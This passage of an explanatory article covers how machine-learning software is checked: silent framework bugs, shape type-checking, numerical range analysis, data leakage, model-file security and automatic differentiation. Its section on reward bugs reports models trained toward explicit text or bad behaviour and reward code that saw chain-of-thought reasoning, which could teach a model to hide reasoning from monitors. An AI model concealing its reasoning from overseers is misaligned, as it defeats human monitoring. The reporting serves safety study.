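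Comparing parts of the run with a reference worked much better than convergence checks for silent problems. These comparisons found 29 of the 32 first, while convergence checks found only one first. Convergence checks were the first to find 20 of the more noticeable problems, including most of the failures that depend on text length.

More than half of Plumbline's problems were silent, compared with 24.3% in Chen's collection. The difference is probably partly because the Amazon team systematically searched for errors, while Chen's collection, like the catalogues of script bugs, leaves out bugs that nobody noticed. But the team tested recently released models, whose code few people had used, so its figure does not show what share of bugs are silent in frameworks in general.

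Plumbline can check only what it has a reference for. It did not check the layers of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash because that model had no suitable independent implementation. Of the 61 faults, 27 were in other software that the frameworks depend on.

### Bugs in what training rewards

After a language model has learned to predict text, companies often train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, software gives the attempt a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A bug in the reward code can therefore train the model towards the wrong goal, even if the rest of the system works correctly.

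Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI reported an early case in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They were training a model to write text that people would rate highly, but a code change reversed the sign of the reward. The researchers had instructed raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model quickly learned to write only that, and its output was fluent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

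*Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a different mistake, made while training the model that became Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. One set of examples showed an assistant behaving badly and then reporting it. The model should have been trained only to make the report, but a bug trained it on everything the assistant did, so it also learned the bad behaviour. It went along with harmful text placed in its side of a conversation about twice as often as an earlier model had at a comparable stage. Anthropic fixed the bug and restarted training from a point before the error.

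Another of Anthropic's bugs involved the reward code's access to the reasoning that models write before they answer. The company generally avoids rewarding or penalising this reasoning. A model that scores better when its reasoning looks good may learn to leave out whatever looks bad, which would make the reasoning less useful to people who monitor it.

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error affected graphical-interface tasks, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. It had also affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed how the model reasons, but thought it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep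 secrets or to reason without writing its thoughts down. The company reviews training tasks for faulty rewards beforehand and has fixed numerous problems that way, but it has not measured how well the review works.

Anthropic's August 2026 report, which Zvi also quotes, put the share at 5.1% for Mythos Preview and gave figures for later models, including 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic acknowledged that it had found more leaks after believing almost all of them were gone. According to Zvi, the company now thinks the leaks substantially reduced how well people can monitor Mythos Preview through its reasoning.

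Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggests that reading 100 random inputs to the reward code could have caught the largest leak of chain of thought (CoT), the model's written reasoning. If 8% of inputs contain reasoning, the chance of finding none in 100 is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same audit would almost certainly have missed a separate leak in Opus 4.6, which affected fewer than 0.01% of samples.

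For rarer leaks, Redwood Research proposes an automatic test: change the reasoning in a recorded attempt, leave everything else alone, and see whether the reward changes. In symbols, the code should satisfy

*R*(task, reasoning, answer) = *R*(task, other reasoning, answer)

for every task, every answer and any two pieces of reasoning. Whether a reward captures what people want is much harder to specify.

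## Can mismatched tensor shapes be caught before a program runs?

Whether two tensors fit together depends only on a few whole numbers, so it is easier to specify precisely than what a reward should measure. Wrong shapes are also among the most common bugs in both scripts and frameworks. Frameworks check shapes only when an operation runs, so a mismatch in the first layer stops the program within seconds, but one in the code that tests the finished model may stop it only after days of training. Static analysis can find both mismatches before the program starts.

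### The rule for matrix products

A matrix with *n* rows and *k* columns can be multiplied by one with *k* rows and *m* columns, and the result has *n* rows and *m* columns. Written as a typing rule, with the conditions above the line and the conclusion below it:

```
A : n by k      B : k by m
--------------------------
      A × B : n by m
```

The two inner sizes must agree because each entry of the result comes from pairing the numbers in a row of *A* with those in a column of *B*.

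This rule and a few simpler ones are enough to check the digit classifier. Each picture in a batch is a row, so the weight matrix goes on the right in each multiplication.

| Step | Shapes that go in | Shape that comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Load a batch | | 32 by 28 by 28 |
| Flatten each picture | 32 by 28 by 28 | 32 by 784 |
| Multiply by the hidden layer's weights | 32 by 784, 784 by 128 | 32 by 128 |
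| Add the biases, replace negatives with zero | 32 by 128, 128 | 32 by 128 |
| Multiply by the output layer's weights | 32 by 128, 128 by 10 | 32 by 10 |
| Add the biases | 32 by 10, 10 | 32 by 10 |

In PyTorch the programmer specifies both the input size and the output size of each layer. Suppose they write 80 and 10 for the output layer instead of 128 and 10. The second product is then a 32 by 128 matrix times an 80 by 10 matrix, which breaks the rule because 128 is not 80. The check doesn't need pictures, weights or the batch size. With a symbol *B* in place of 32, the same few lines cover batches of every size.

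### Why real programs are harder

Flattening needs a different kind of rule. It is a reshape, which rearranges a tensor's entries into a new shape, and a reshape is legal if the number of entries stays the same. Here 28 × 28 = 784, so the reshape is legal. When the sizes are unknown, the condition becomes an equation between products of unknowns, and the number of dimensions may be unknown too. *Gradual Tensor Shape Checking* (Hattori, Kobayashi and Sato, 2022) notes that no algorithm can infer tensor shapes for every program.

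Broadcasting makes mismatches harder to catch because it allows many tensors with different shapes to be combined. When a program adds two tensors, the framework lines up their sizes from the right. Each pair of sizes must be equal, or one of the two must be 1 or missing, in which case the framework repeats that tensor along the dimension. Adding the 128 biases to a 32-by-128 array works this way. *Compile-Time Tensor Shape Checking via Staged Shape-Dependent Types* (Suwa and Igarashi, 2026) gives a less obvious example, in which adding a tensor of shape 5 by 3 by 1 by 10 to one of shape 3 by 4 by 10 produces a tensor of shape 5 by 3 by 4 by 10.

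Some tensor sizes are not known until the program runs. An image file may have one colour channel or three, and when an operation keeps only the positive entries of a tensor, the size of its output depends on how many there are. PyTorch also has thousands of operations, and a checker needs a shape rule for each one it supports.

### Analysing a script as it stands

The least demanding tools can check a script that has no shape annotations. Ariadne and its successor, Pythia, do this for TensorFlow programs. In *A Static Analyzer for Detecting Tensor Shape Errors in Deep Neural Network* (2021), Jhoo, Park and colleagues tried Pythia on a handful of matrix products. Pythia caught a plain mismatch but missed three others, in which the program had computed a size as a remainder, picked one row of a tensor or taken a slice. It also raised a false alarm about a size that an earlier `if` had set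 correctly. Jhoo's team chose these examples to show gaps in a rival tool, so the results are weak evidence of how often Pythia fails in practice.

The team's own tool, PyTea, analyses PyTorch scripts by first translating them into a small language in which each PyTorch function only transforms shapes. It then follows every path through the program, gives each unknown quantity a symbol, and records hard constraints, which describe the inputs and the branches taken, and soft constraints, which are the conditions the operations require.

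Take a script that loads a picture from a file, resizes it to 28 by 28 and reshapes it into 784 numbers. If the picture has *c* colour channels, the constraints are

1 ≤ *c* ≤ 4 (hard)

*c* × 28 × 28 = 784 (soft)

PyTea passes the constraints to Z3, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together. Z3 looks for values that satisfy the hard constraints and break a soft one. Here *c* = 3 does so, so the script will crash on a colour picture even if every test used grey ones. If no such values exist on any path, the script is free of shape errors, provided that PyTea's rules and assumptions match the script. Z3 may also run out of time, in which case PyTea reports the result as unknown.

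PyTea unrolls any loop with a fixed number of rounds, but it analyses the loop over the training data for only two cases, a full batch and a smaller last one. Checking these two cases is enough to find a bug that testing can easily miss. Suppose a version of the digit classifier uses batches of 64 and flattens each with `reshape(64, -1)`, where the −1 makes PyTorch work out the other size. The 60,000 pictures fill 937 batches, with 32 left over. Those 32 pictures contain 32 × 784 = 25,088 numbers, which is also 64 × 392, so the reshape succeeds but puts half a picture in each row. The next layer requires rows of 784, so the program crashes at step 938. With a batch size of 32 and `reshape(32, -1)`, the bug never appears, because 32 divides 60,000 exactly.

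Branches inside a network can multiply the paths. A network of 24 blocks that each randomly apply or skip their layer has 2²⁴ paths, more than 16 million. PyTea keeps only one side of a branch when it can establish that both sides return the same shape and have no other effects.

Jhoo and colleagues tested PyTea on the 11 projects in PyTorch's official collection of examples, after inserting a shape error just before each loss calculation. PyTea analysed six projects unmodified and three more after changes to their code, and found the inserted error in all nine, in under two and a half seconds each. The other two used libraries that PyTea did not support. The inserted errors were all of one simple kind, so this result mainly shows that PyTea can follow shapes through to the end of a program. PyTea also found all six shape errors the team had collected from Stack Overflow, and one real bug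 in the official examples, a script that failed on grey images. The team describes PyTea as a bug-finder and not a verifier, since in principle it can miss errors and raise false alarms, although it did neither in these tests.

*Tensors Fitting Perfectly* (Paszke and Saeta, 2021) describes a Google tool for the Swift language that reports an error only if it can prove that the program must fail. This approach misses more bugs but rarely raises false alarms. The tool can also fill in missing sizes. In one example, the programmer leaves a layer's input size blank, and the tool works out from the rest of the network that it must be 8 × 8 × 5 = 320. No algorithm can decide every problem in the logic the tool uses, but the solver Z3 solved every representative example that Paszke and Saeta tried.

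### Asking the programmer for help

Gradual typing lets programmers annotate as much or as little as they like. GraTen, a tool Hattori and colleagues built for OCaml, infers tensor shapes where it can. Where it can't show that an operation is safe, it inserts a runtime check. The programmer can add an annotation to make that check unnecessary.

Of 26 example programs, 10 needed neither annotations nor run-time checks. Another seven needed no checks after the team annotated them, and the other nine kept at least one. In one program, two annotations removed 38 of 40 checks. Most of the annotations concerned branches, recursive functions and similar places where inference loses precision. Some checks are unavoidable, such as the one on a tensor read from a file, because the source code does not determine the tensor's shape.

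Migeed, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing Shape Analysis with Gradual Types*, use partial annotations in PyTorch to find programs that would crash on every input. In their example, a network applies two convolutions to the same image, one built for two channels and the other for four. The annotation specifies only that the input has four dimensions of unknown size. The method tries to find a number for each unknown size and detects the error because no number of channels fits both convolutions.

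In languages with dependent types, such as Idris, a matrix's type includes its size, and the type checker proves that the sizes fit. The programmer may have to supply part of the proof. Suwa and Igarashi give the example of stacking a matrix with *m* rows, one with *k* rows and the first one again, which gives *m* + *k* + *m* rows. If the next operation expects *k* + 2*m*, the programmer must state and prove a lemma that the two are equal, and a small change to the program can require a new lemma. Automatic provers remove some of this work, but the time they take is hard to predict.

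Their own system, published in April 2026, avoids the proofs by running the program in two stages. The first stage, at compile time, computes only the sizes, as actual numbers. It compares them and generates code for those shapes. With *m* = 2 and *k* = 1, it finds that 2 + 1 + 2 and 1 + 2 × 2 both equal 5, and continues. The second stage runs the tensor computation. Suwa and Igarashi proved that if the first stage succeeds, the code it generates contains no shape mismatch. The guarantee covers only the sizes used in that compilation, whereas the lemma holds for all *m* and *k*. To test the design, they ported ten example programs for OCaml's version of PyTorch to their language by hand.

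In Python, programmers more often use jaxtyping, a library for annotations that a companion package checks while the program runs. In its notation, a function that follows the matrix rule begins like this:

```
def product(a: Float[Tensor, "n k"],
            b: Float[Tensor, "k m"]) -> Float[Tensor, "n m"]:
```

Each time the program calls the function, the checker confirms that `k` has the same value in both arguments. It catches an ordinary mismatch hardly any earlier than the framework would. The annotations are more useful when the framework would not have raised an error.

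### Pyrefly

Pyrefly, Meta's type checker for Python, has an experimental feature that checks similar annotations without running the program. The digit classifier, without its biases, would look like this:

```
def scores[B: IntVar](
    x:  Tensor[[B, 784]],
    w1: Tensor[[784, 128]],
    w2: Tensor[[128, 10]],
) -> Tensor[[B, 10]]:
    h = torch.relu(x @ w1)    # inferred: Tensor[[B, 128]]
    return h @ w2             # inferred: Tensor[[B, 10]]
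```

`B` is a symbolic dimension that stands for any size. The programmer annotates the function's inputs and output, and Pyrefly infers the shapes in between and displays them in the editor. Many programmers already write these shapes in comments, but no tool checks them there. If `w2` were 80 by 10, Pyrefly would reject the last line.

Dimensions can also be expressions, such as `4 * D` or `H // 2`, where `//` divides and rounds down, so Pyrefly needs a way to tell whether two expressions are equal. Pyrefly's *Talk*, from the conference PyCon US 2026, explains that the tool simplifies both expressions by a fixed set of rules and then compares the results symbol by symbol. One of the rules turns (*H* − 1) × 2 + 2 into *H* × 2. This simplification should also show that *m* + *k* + *m* equals *k* + 2*m*, with no lemma from the programmer. Pyrefly has no solver and never needs to determine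 whether some *X* satisfies 13 = *X* + 6, the kind of problem that PyTea passes to Z3.

The method fails on some equations that hold only under a condition the program doesn't state. According to Pyrefly's *Shape Types*, the tool simplifies (*a* × *b*) // *b* to *a*, but correctly leaves *N* × (*X* // *N*) as it is, because that expression equals *X* only when *N* divides *X*. If *X* is 10 and *N* is 3, the result is 3 × 3 = 9. Language models often contain this expression because their attention layers split a dimension of size *D* into *N* equal parts, called heads, and later join them. The programmer knows that *N* divides *D* but can't declare this, so Pyrefly reports an error in correct code, and the programmer has to suppress the error. The talk suggests letting programmers attach such facts to a dimension when they declare it.

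To cover PyTorch's thousands of operations, the developers write a shape rule for each. An ordinary type signature is enough for a matrix product. For more complicated operations they write a small function, in a very restricted form of Python, that computes the output shape from the input shape. Consider `repeat`, which copies a tensor a given number of times along each dimension. Its shape function is in essence one line:

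```
[size * times for size, times in zip(shape, repeats)]
```

Repeating a 32-by-10 tensor twice along the first dimension and three times along the second gives 64 by 30. PyTorch's own compiler uses the same idea, with a fake version of each operation that handles shapes but no data. People can add a shape function without changing Pyrefly itself, but if the function differs from the real operation, Pyrefly will accept wrong programs or reject correct ones.

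Pyrefly also cannot track some shapes. Multiplying a tracked size by an ordinary Python integer gives an untracked size. Lists whose entries all have different shapes cause problems, as they would for most Python type checkers. When a size depends on the data, as when a program selects a varying number of words from a text, the documentation recommends the plain type `Tensor`, which leaves the shape unknown. Pyrefly accepts a tensor of unknown shape where a known shape is expected, and if the programmer annotates that tensor with a shape, Pyrefly does not check the annotation. If Pyrefly reports no errors, this therefore means only that the shapes it could track are consistent.

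Adding the annotations may take less effort than it once did. The designer annotated the first model, a small language model called nanoGPT, by hand, and then used an AI agent to convert other open-source models. Two attempts were usually enough. The feature now covers NumPy and JAX as well as PyTorch, but Pyrefly does not show shape errors unless programmers switch the checks on.

### Errors with legal shapes

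Suppose a network has a single output and estimates how many degrees each handwritten digit leans to one side. For a batch of 32 pictures its predictions form a 32-by-1 array, while the correct answers often come as a plain list of 32 numbers. The programmer subtracts one from the other to compute the error. Broadcasting treats the list as a 1-by-32 array and repeats both, so the result is a 32-by-32 array that contains the difference between every prediction and every answer:

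*d*ᵢⱼ = *p*ᵢ − *t*ⱼ

Only the 32 entries on the diagonal compare a prediction with its own answer. Averaging the squares of all 1,024 entries gives

mean of *d*ᵢⱼ² = mean of (*p*ᵢ − *t̄*)² + variance of *t*

where *t̄* is the average answer in the batch. The second term does not depend on the network. The first is smallest when every prediction equals *t̄*, so training pushes the network towards giving the same estimate for every picture. With just two pictures, whose digits lean by 0 and 10 degrees, perfect predictions have a loss of 50, while answering 5 both times gives 25.

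No operation here breaks a shape rule. The loss is a single number, as it should be, and falls during training until the network predicts the average. Paszke and Saeta warn that implicit broadcasting can mask shape errors.

An annotation can catch the mistake if it states what the programmer intended. *JaxTyping*, a blog post by geeksilas, shows a function whose two arguments must both have the shape `"n"`. Passing it a 3-by-1 array raises an error, although the addition inside would have run. A loss function annotated this way would reject the 32-by-1 predictions, and with Pyrefly's annotations the error could be caught before the program starts. Annotating the predictions as *B* by 1 and the answers as *B* would be accurate, but it would catch the mistake only if the programmer also annotated the difference, because broadcasting allows the subtraction. Even without annotations on the loss,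 Pyrefly's editor display can help by showing 32 by 32 next to a variable that should hold 32 errors. JAX also has a setting that forbids broadcasting between tensors with different numbers of dimensions, which would stop this subtraction.

Shape checks cannot detect a swap between two dimensions of the same size. Hattori and colleagues point out that mixing up the height and width of square images causes no error but makes a network perform worse. Every MNIST image is 28 by 28, so serving code that swapped the rows and columns of each image would pass every check in the table above.

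The same thing happened to a whole language model. When Wen and colleagues tested the training of gpt-oss-20b with Plumbline, they found that the loading code had transposed a matrix, swapping its rows and columns, in each of the model's 32 experts, the sub-networks that divide the work within its layers. These matrices are square, so transposing them doesn't change their shape. The loss began at 17.08 instead of 1.48. Since the loss is −ln *p*, the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token was about one in 26 million instead of about 23%, far worse than random guessing. Training still reduced the loss, and the error was found only when someone read the conversion code. A comparison of gradients with a reference then confirmed it.

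Naming the dimensions could expose some transpositions. In jaxtyping, the names `"in out"` would not help with a square matrix, because the checker compares the sizes behind the names, and these are equal. Pyrefly compares the symbols, so in a function written for any sizes `In` and `Out`, it would reject a product that uses the matrix the wrong way round, even if every caller passed square ones. But the weights of gpt-oss-20b came from a file, which gives the sizes only as numbers, and transposing a square matrix does not change them.

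## What else can static analysis find in machine-learning code?

Besides tensor shapes, static analysis can track the range of values in each tensor to find a division by zero, and it can track where data came from to find test data that has influenced training. Much of a machine-learning framework is ordinary software, so the usual tools for finding type and memory errors apply to it.

### Numbers out of range

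The TensorFlow tutorial that crashed after about 8,000 training steps took the logarithm of a probability that had rounded to zero. Abstract interpretation can find such a bug before training starts. It runs a program on sets of values instead of single values, and the simplest sets are intervals. The analyser starts with an interval for each input and computes one for every later result, using rules such as

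[*a*, *b*] + [*c*, *d*] = [*a* + *c*, *b* + *d*]

[*a*, *b*] − [*c*, *d*] = [*a* − *d*, *b* − *c*]

*Reliability Assurance for Deep Neural Network Architectures Against Numerical Defects* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a network with two inputs and two outputs. The network computes log(softmax(*Wx* + *b*)), and every input, weight and bias lies between −10 and 10.

| Step | Interval for each entry |
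|---|---|
| Input *x* | [−10, 10] |
| Multiply by *W* (a sum of two products) | [−200, 200] |
| Add *b* | [−210, 210] |
| Softmax | [0, 1] |
| Logarithm | Warning: the input may be 0 |

Softmax never returns zero in exact mathematics, but the 32-bit format has no positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵. Li's team found weights and an input that give scores of 100.9 and −100.9. The probability for the second score is then 1/(1 + *e*²⁰¹·⁸), or about 2 × 10⁻⁸⁸, which rounds to zero.

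The result depends on the assumed range of the weights. Suppose every weight in the digit classifier lies between −0.01 and 0.01. With pixels between 0 and 1, no hidden value can exceed 784 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 7.85. The scores then stay within about 10.06 of zero, no probability can fall below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the logarithm is safe. If the weights can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the bound on the scores grows to 128 × 785 + 1 = 100,481, and the analyser has to warn that the logarithm may be unsafe.

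Static analysis has to assume ranges for the weights, because nobody knows before training where they will end up. *Detecting Numerical Bugs in Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool, DEBAR, whose ranges come mostly from the functions that set the starting weights. Zhang, Ren and colleagues used −1 to 1 for weights that start at zero, and the full range of the number format where they had no better estimate. Li and colleagues suggest −1 to 1 for ResNet-50, an image network, because its trained weights typically lie in that range. If training moves a weight outside the assumed range, the guarantee no longer applies.

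Intervals also lose the relations between values, as they did in binary search. In an example based on real code, a program computes a rectangle's left edge as *c* − *o* and its right edge as *c* + *o*, and later divides by the area. If *c* is between −1 and 1 and *o* is between 1 and 2, the left edge lies in [−3, 0] and the right edge in [0, 3]. Subtracting these intervals gives a width in [0, 6], which includes zero. But the width is really

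(*c* + *o*) − (*c* − *o*) = 2*o*

which is at least 2. DEBAR avoids this false alarm by recording linear equations between values. It also saves time by keeping one interval for a whole tensor, and splits the tensor only where the program treats its parts differently. A version with an interval for every entry ran past a 30-minute limit on 33 networks.

DEBAR found all the known bugs in nine networks without a false alarm. On 48 larger networks from TensorFlow's collection of research models, it gave 529 warnings, of which 230 (43%) were false. *Correctness of Codes using Deep Learning Platforms* gives a false-positive rate of 7.7%. This appears to be the share of safe operations that DEBAR flagged, which is low because most operations are safe. The 43% figure is more useful to a programmer who has to read the warnings.

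Li's team built RANUM, a successor to DEBAR, and tested both tools on 63 real programs with 79 known numerical defects. RANUM found all 79 and DEBAR found 48. The ones DEBAR missed were in PyTorch programs, whose sequence of operations can depend on the data. These figures don't cover false alarms, but RANUM can help confirm a warning. It searches for weights and an input that trigger the failure, then for a training example that would produce those weights in one step. This search succeeded in 93% of runs.

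Even a real defect may be harmless. Of 53 defects that the team traced to projects on GitHub, 13 needed no fix, in some cases because the project used only one fixed set of weights. For the others, RANUM usually generated a fix at least as good as the developers'. In two exceptions, both involving logarithms, the developers had added 10⁻⁶ to the input, while RANUM replaced any input below 10⁻⁶ with 10⁻⁶. This cuts off the gradient for those inputs, which makes training harder.

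If a sound analyser of this kind gives no warnings, none of the operations it checks can receive an invalid value while the inputs and weights stay within their ranges. DEBAR checks only a short list of risky operations, and the list omits multiplication, which can overflow. The guarantee covers bad weights as well as good ones. For example, a digit classifier whose weights are all zero never takes the logarithm of zero, because it gives every digit a probability of 1/10.

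### Test data that leaks into training

A model's score on test data is meaningful only if that data had no influence on training. When it did, programmers call the fault data leakage. It often happens while a script prepares the data, as in this example, which rescales each column of a table to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

```
scaler.fit(table)                  # mean and spread of all rows
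scaled = scaler.transform(table)
train, test = split(scaled)
model.fit(train)
model.score(test)
```

The scaler computes its averages from every row, including the rows that later become test data, so the scaled training rows depend on the test rows. Splitting the table first and fitting the scaler only on the training rows prevents this. The digit classifier doesn't have this leak because it divides pixel values by 255 regardless of what the pictures contain.

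A leak through a scaler often changes the score very little, but other leaks can change it a lot. In *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022) generated 200 rows of 10,000 random numbers and gave each row a random label, 0 or 1. No model can be expected to label more than half of new rows correctly. Their script picked the 25 columns that best matched the labels across all 200 rows before splitting the data into training and test rows. The measured accuracy was 76%, because some of the 10,000 columns matched the labels by chance, and picking them using all the rows favored columns that also matched in the test rows.

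The rule that both scripts break is called non-interference:

weights(training rows, test rows) = weights(training rows, other test rows)

Yang's team built a static analyser that looks for violations by tracing how data flows between variables. The team labelled functions in common libraries by whether they process each row separately, such as division by 255, or combine rows, such as an average. In the script above, `fit` combines all the rows of `table`, and `transform` carries the result into `train`. Since `test` comes from the same table, the analyser reports a leak.

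It also reports scripts that train directly on test rows, and scripts that use the same test data repeatedly with no fresh data for a final test. Programmers tend to keep whichever model scores best on the reused data, so that score is likely to be too high.

The team ran the analyser on 107,603 notebooks (documents that combine code with its results) from GitHub. It reported at least one leak in 29.6% of them. Repeated use of test data was the most common kind, at 18.5%, followed by leaks during preparation at 12.3% and training on test rows at 6.5%. Among notebooks that scale their data, about a third had a preparation leak. Even among tutorials, 16.2% had a leak. Preparation leaks are hard to spot by reading because an average of 293 lines separated the cause from the training it affected.

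The true rates are probably higher. The researchers labelled 100 random notebooks by hand and found leaks in 40. The analyser reported 41 leaks in this sample, all but one of them real, and missed 19 others. Some errors come from its simplifying assumptions. For example, it normally assumes that two parts of a table share no rows, so it would miss the leak in a script that trains on rows 1 to 100 and tests on rows 51 onwards.

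Non-interference concerns how a program uses its data. A script that satisfies it can still train a useless model, though the test score should then be poor.

### Types, memory and model files

PyTorch's developers run a type checker on the framework's own Python code. PyTorch switched from an older checker, MyPy, to Pyrefly, which cut the time for a full check from 50.6 seconds to 5.5. The switch exposed numerous bugs, partly because MyPy, outside its strict mode, skips the contents of functions that have no type annotations. It would therefore accept this function, which fails whenever a program calls it, because Python cannot add a number to text:

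```
def foo():
    return 1 + ""
```

Type checking guarantees nothing where the checker cannot determine the types, and it does not cover the C++ code that performs much of a framework's computation.

C++ allows errors that Python prevents. Suppose a language model keeps a table with one row of numbers for each of 50,000 words, and a program tries to read row 60,000. Python raises an error when a program reads past the end of a list, but C++ code that does not check the row number may read whatever lies in memory after the table. The program might crash or reveal private data. If it writes to the wrong place, an attacker may be able to take control of it. TensorFlow's developers put checks in its C++ operations, and a single missing check can create a vulnerability.

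A Python type checker accepts the request for row 60,000 because 60,000 is an integer. An analyser that reads only the C++ code doesn't have the number, which comes from Python. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) write in *Rise From The Ashes* that static analysis for frameworks is scarce because frameworks mix these languages and because the state of tensors is hard to track.

Model files are another risk. PyTorch has long saved weights with pickle, Python's general format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and these instructions can call almost any function, including one that deletes files. Loading a downloaded model can therefore run an attacker's code. The `weights_only=True` option in PyTorch's loading function is meant to prevent this by allowing only tensors and a few other simple types.

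In April 2025 PyTorch's developers disclosed that a specially made file could run commands even with this option on. The vulnerability, CVE-2025-32434, affected versions up to 2.5.1, and version 2.6.0 fixed it. A simple static check can find scripts that load files without the option, but it would not have flagged scripts that used it as recommended, because the error was in PyTorch itself. Safe loading also does not make the weights trustworthy, because a file will still load normally after an attacker has altered its weights.

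### Proofs for 123 libraries

A proof can rule out memory errors completely, but such proofs used to take years of expert work. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude wrote proofs for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026), the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs.

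A fuzz test is a small program that passes arbitrary data to a library. The project turned such tests into specifications. Claude proved that each test ends normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 tests and rely on a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a processor design.

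OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines for the proof assistant Rocq. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needs around 600,000 lines. Nobody has to read the proofs, but people do have to trust the specifications and the model of the computer. They don't have to trust the compiler, because the proofs are about the machine code it produced.

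Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes. One was a buffer overflow (a write past the end of a block of memory) in the XML library libexpat. Separately, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression library follows the published standard for its format. This is a stronger result than proving that the code doesn't crash, because it also covers what the code computes.

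Frameworks would be harder to verify. The 239 tests use a single thread, while PyTorch and TensorFlow run many threads and do much of their computation in GPU kernels, which need separate proofs. Many training servers also use x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model than RISC-V's. However, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the security firm Zellic believes is the first published machine-checked proof to cover a complete x86 program running on Linux, including its standard C library.

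A proof that the digit classifier's serving code never crashes could cover every image file up to a given size. The proof would still hold if the code failed to divide the pixels by 255, because the program would still return a digit without crashing. It could also hold for every value of the 101,770 weights, including the random values they have before training.

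## Does automatic differentiation compute the right derivatives?

Code that never crashes can still compute wrong gradients, and a network trained on them may learn badly or not at all. Gradients are easier to specify than most of a training pipeline, because calculus defines the right answer. Researchers have proved that automatic differentiation computes correct gradients in small, idealised programming languages. But tests of PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX have exposed over a hundred bugs in their automatic differentiation code.

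### Forward mode

Take the function *f*(*x*, *y*) = *xy* + sin *x* at *x* = 2 and *y* = 3. A program computes it in three steps:

```
a = x * y       # 6
b = sin(x)      # 0.909
f = a + b       # 6.909
```

However long a program is, each run is a sequence of simple operations like these, and calculus has a derivative rule for each. Forward mode applies the rules while the program runs. It replaces every number with a dual number, a pair (*v*, *v̇*) in which *v* is the ordinary value and *v̇* is the rate at which it changes as one chosen input changes. The rules for this program are

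(*u*, *u̇*) + (*v*, *v̇*) = (*u* + *v*, *u̇* + *v̇*)

(*u*, *u̇*) × (*v*, *v̇*) = (*uv*, *u̇v* + *uv̇*)

sin(*u*, *u̇*) = (sin *u*, *u̇* cos *u*)

To differentiate with respect to *x*, the program starts with *x* = (2, 1) and *y* = (3, 0), because *x* changes at rate 1 and *y* stays fixed. A second pass swaps the 1 and the 0 to differentiate with respect to *y*.

| Step | First pass: change *x* | Second pass: change *y* |
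|---|---|---|
| *x* | (2, 1) | (2, 0) |
| *y* | (3, 0) | (3, 1) |
| *a* = *xy* | (6, 1 × 3 + 2 × 0) = (6, 3) | (6, 0 × 3 + 2 × 1) = (6, 2) |
| *b* = sin *x* | (0.909, −0.416) | (0.909, 0) |
| *f* = *a* + *b* | (6.909, 2.584) | (6.909, 2) |

The derivatives are 2.584 and 2, which match the textbook formulas *y* + cos *x* and *x*.

### Reverse mode

Reverse mode first runs the program normally and stores the intermediate values. It then goes through the steps backwards and computes, for each variable *v*, the rate *v̄* at which the final result changes with *v*.

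| Step, last to first | Update |
|---|---|
| Start | *f̄* = 1 |
| *f* = *a* + *b* | *ā* = 1 and *b̄* = 1 |
| *b* = sin *x* | *x̄* = *b̄* cos *x* = −0.416 |
| *a* = *xy* | *x̄* = −0.416 + *āy* = 2.584 and *ȳ* = *āx* = 2 |

The program uses *x* twice, so *x̄* receives two contributions, and the code has to add them. If it overwrote the first with the second, it would return 3 instead of 2.584.

A single backward pass gives both derivatives. In general, forward mode needs one pass per input and reverse mode needs one per output. The digit classifier has 101,770 weights and one loss, so each training step would need 101,770 passes in forward mode but needs only one in reverse mode. Reverse mode uses more memory, because it must keep many of the intermediate values for the backward pass.

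Finite differences are a simpler way to estimate a derivative. The program runs twice with slightly different inputs:

∂*f*/∂*x* ≈ (*f*(*x* + *ε*, *y*) − *f*(*x* − *ε*, *y*)) / 2*ε*

With *ε* = 1, this gives 2.650 instead of 2.584, because the slope changes between the two points. A smaller *ε* reduces that error but increases the effect of rounding. With *ε* = 0.000001 in the 32-bit format, rounding alone can shift the answer by 0.2. The method would also need 203,540 runs of the digit classifier per training step.

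Symbolic differentiation works on formulas, as people do on paper. It is exact, but the formula for a program can be enormous. *Dual-Numbers Reverse AD for Functional Array Languages* (Smeding, Konarski and colleagues, 2025) discusses a program whose first line is *x*₁ = *x* + *x*, whose second is *x*₂ = *x*₁ + *x*₁, and so on. After 30 lines, the full formula for the result contains over a billion copies of *x*. Automatic differentiation can differentiate the same program in 30 steps because it processes each line once.

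### The correctness theorem

Let *t* be a program, ⟦*t*⟧ the mathematical function it computes, and *D*(*t*) the program that automatic differentiation makes from it. The theorem to prove is

⟦*D*(*t*)⟧ = the derivative of ⟦*t*⟧

The left side depends on rules for rewriting code, and the right side on calculus alone. (In forward mode, "the derivative" here means the function that takes dual numbers and returns the value together with its rate of change.)

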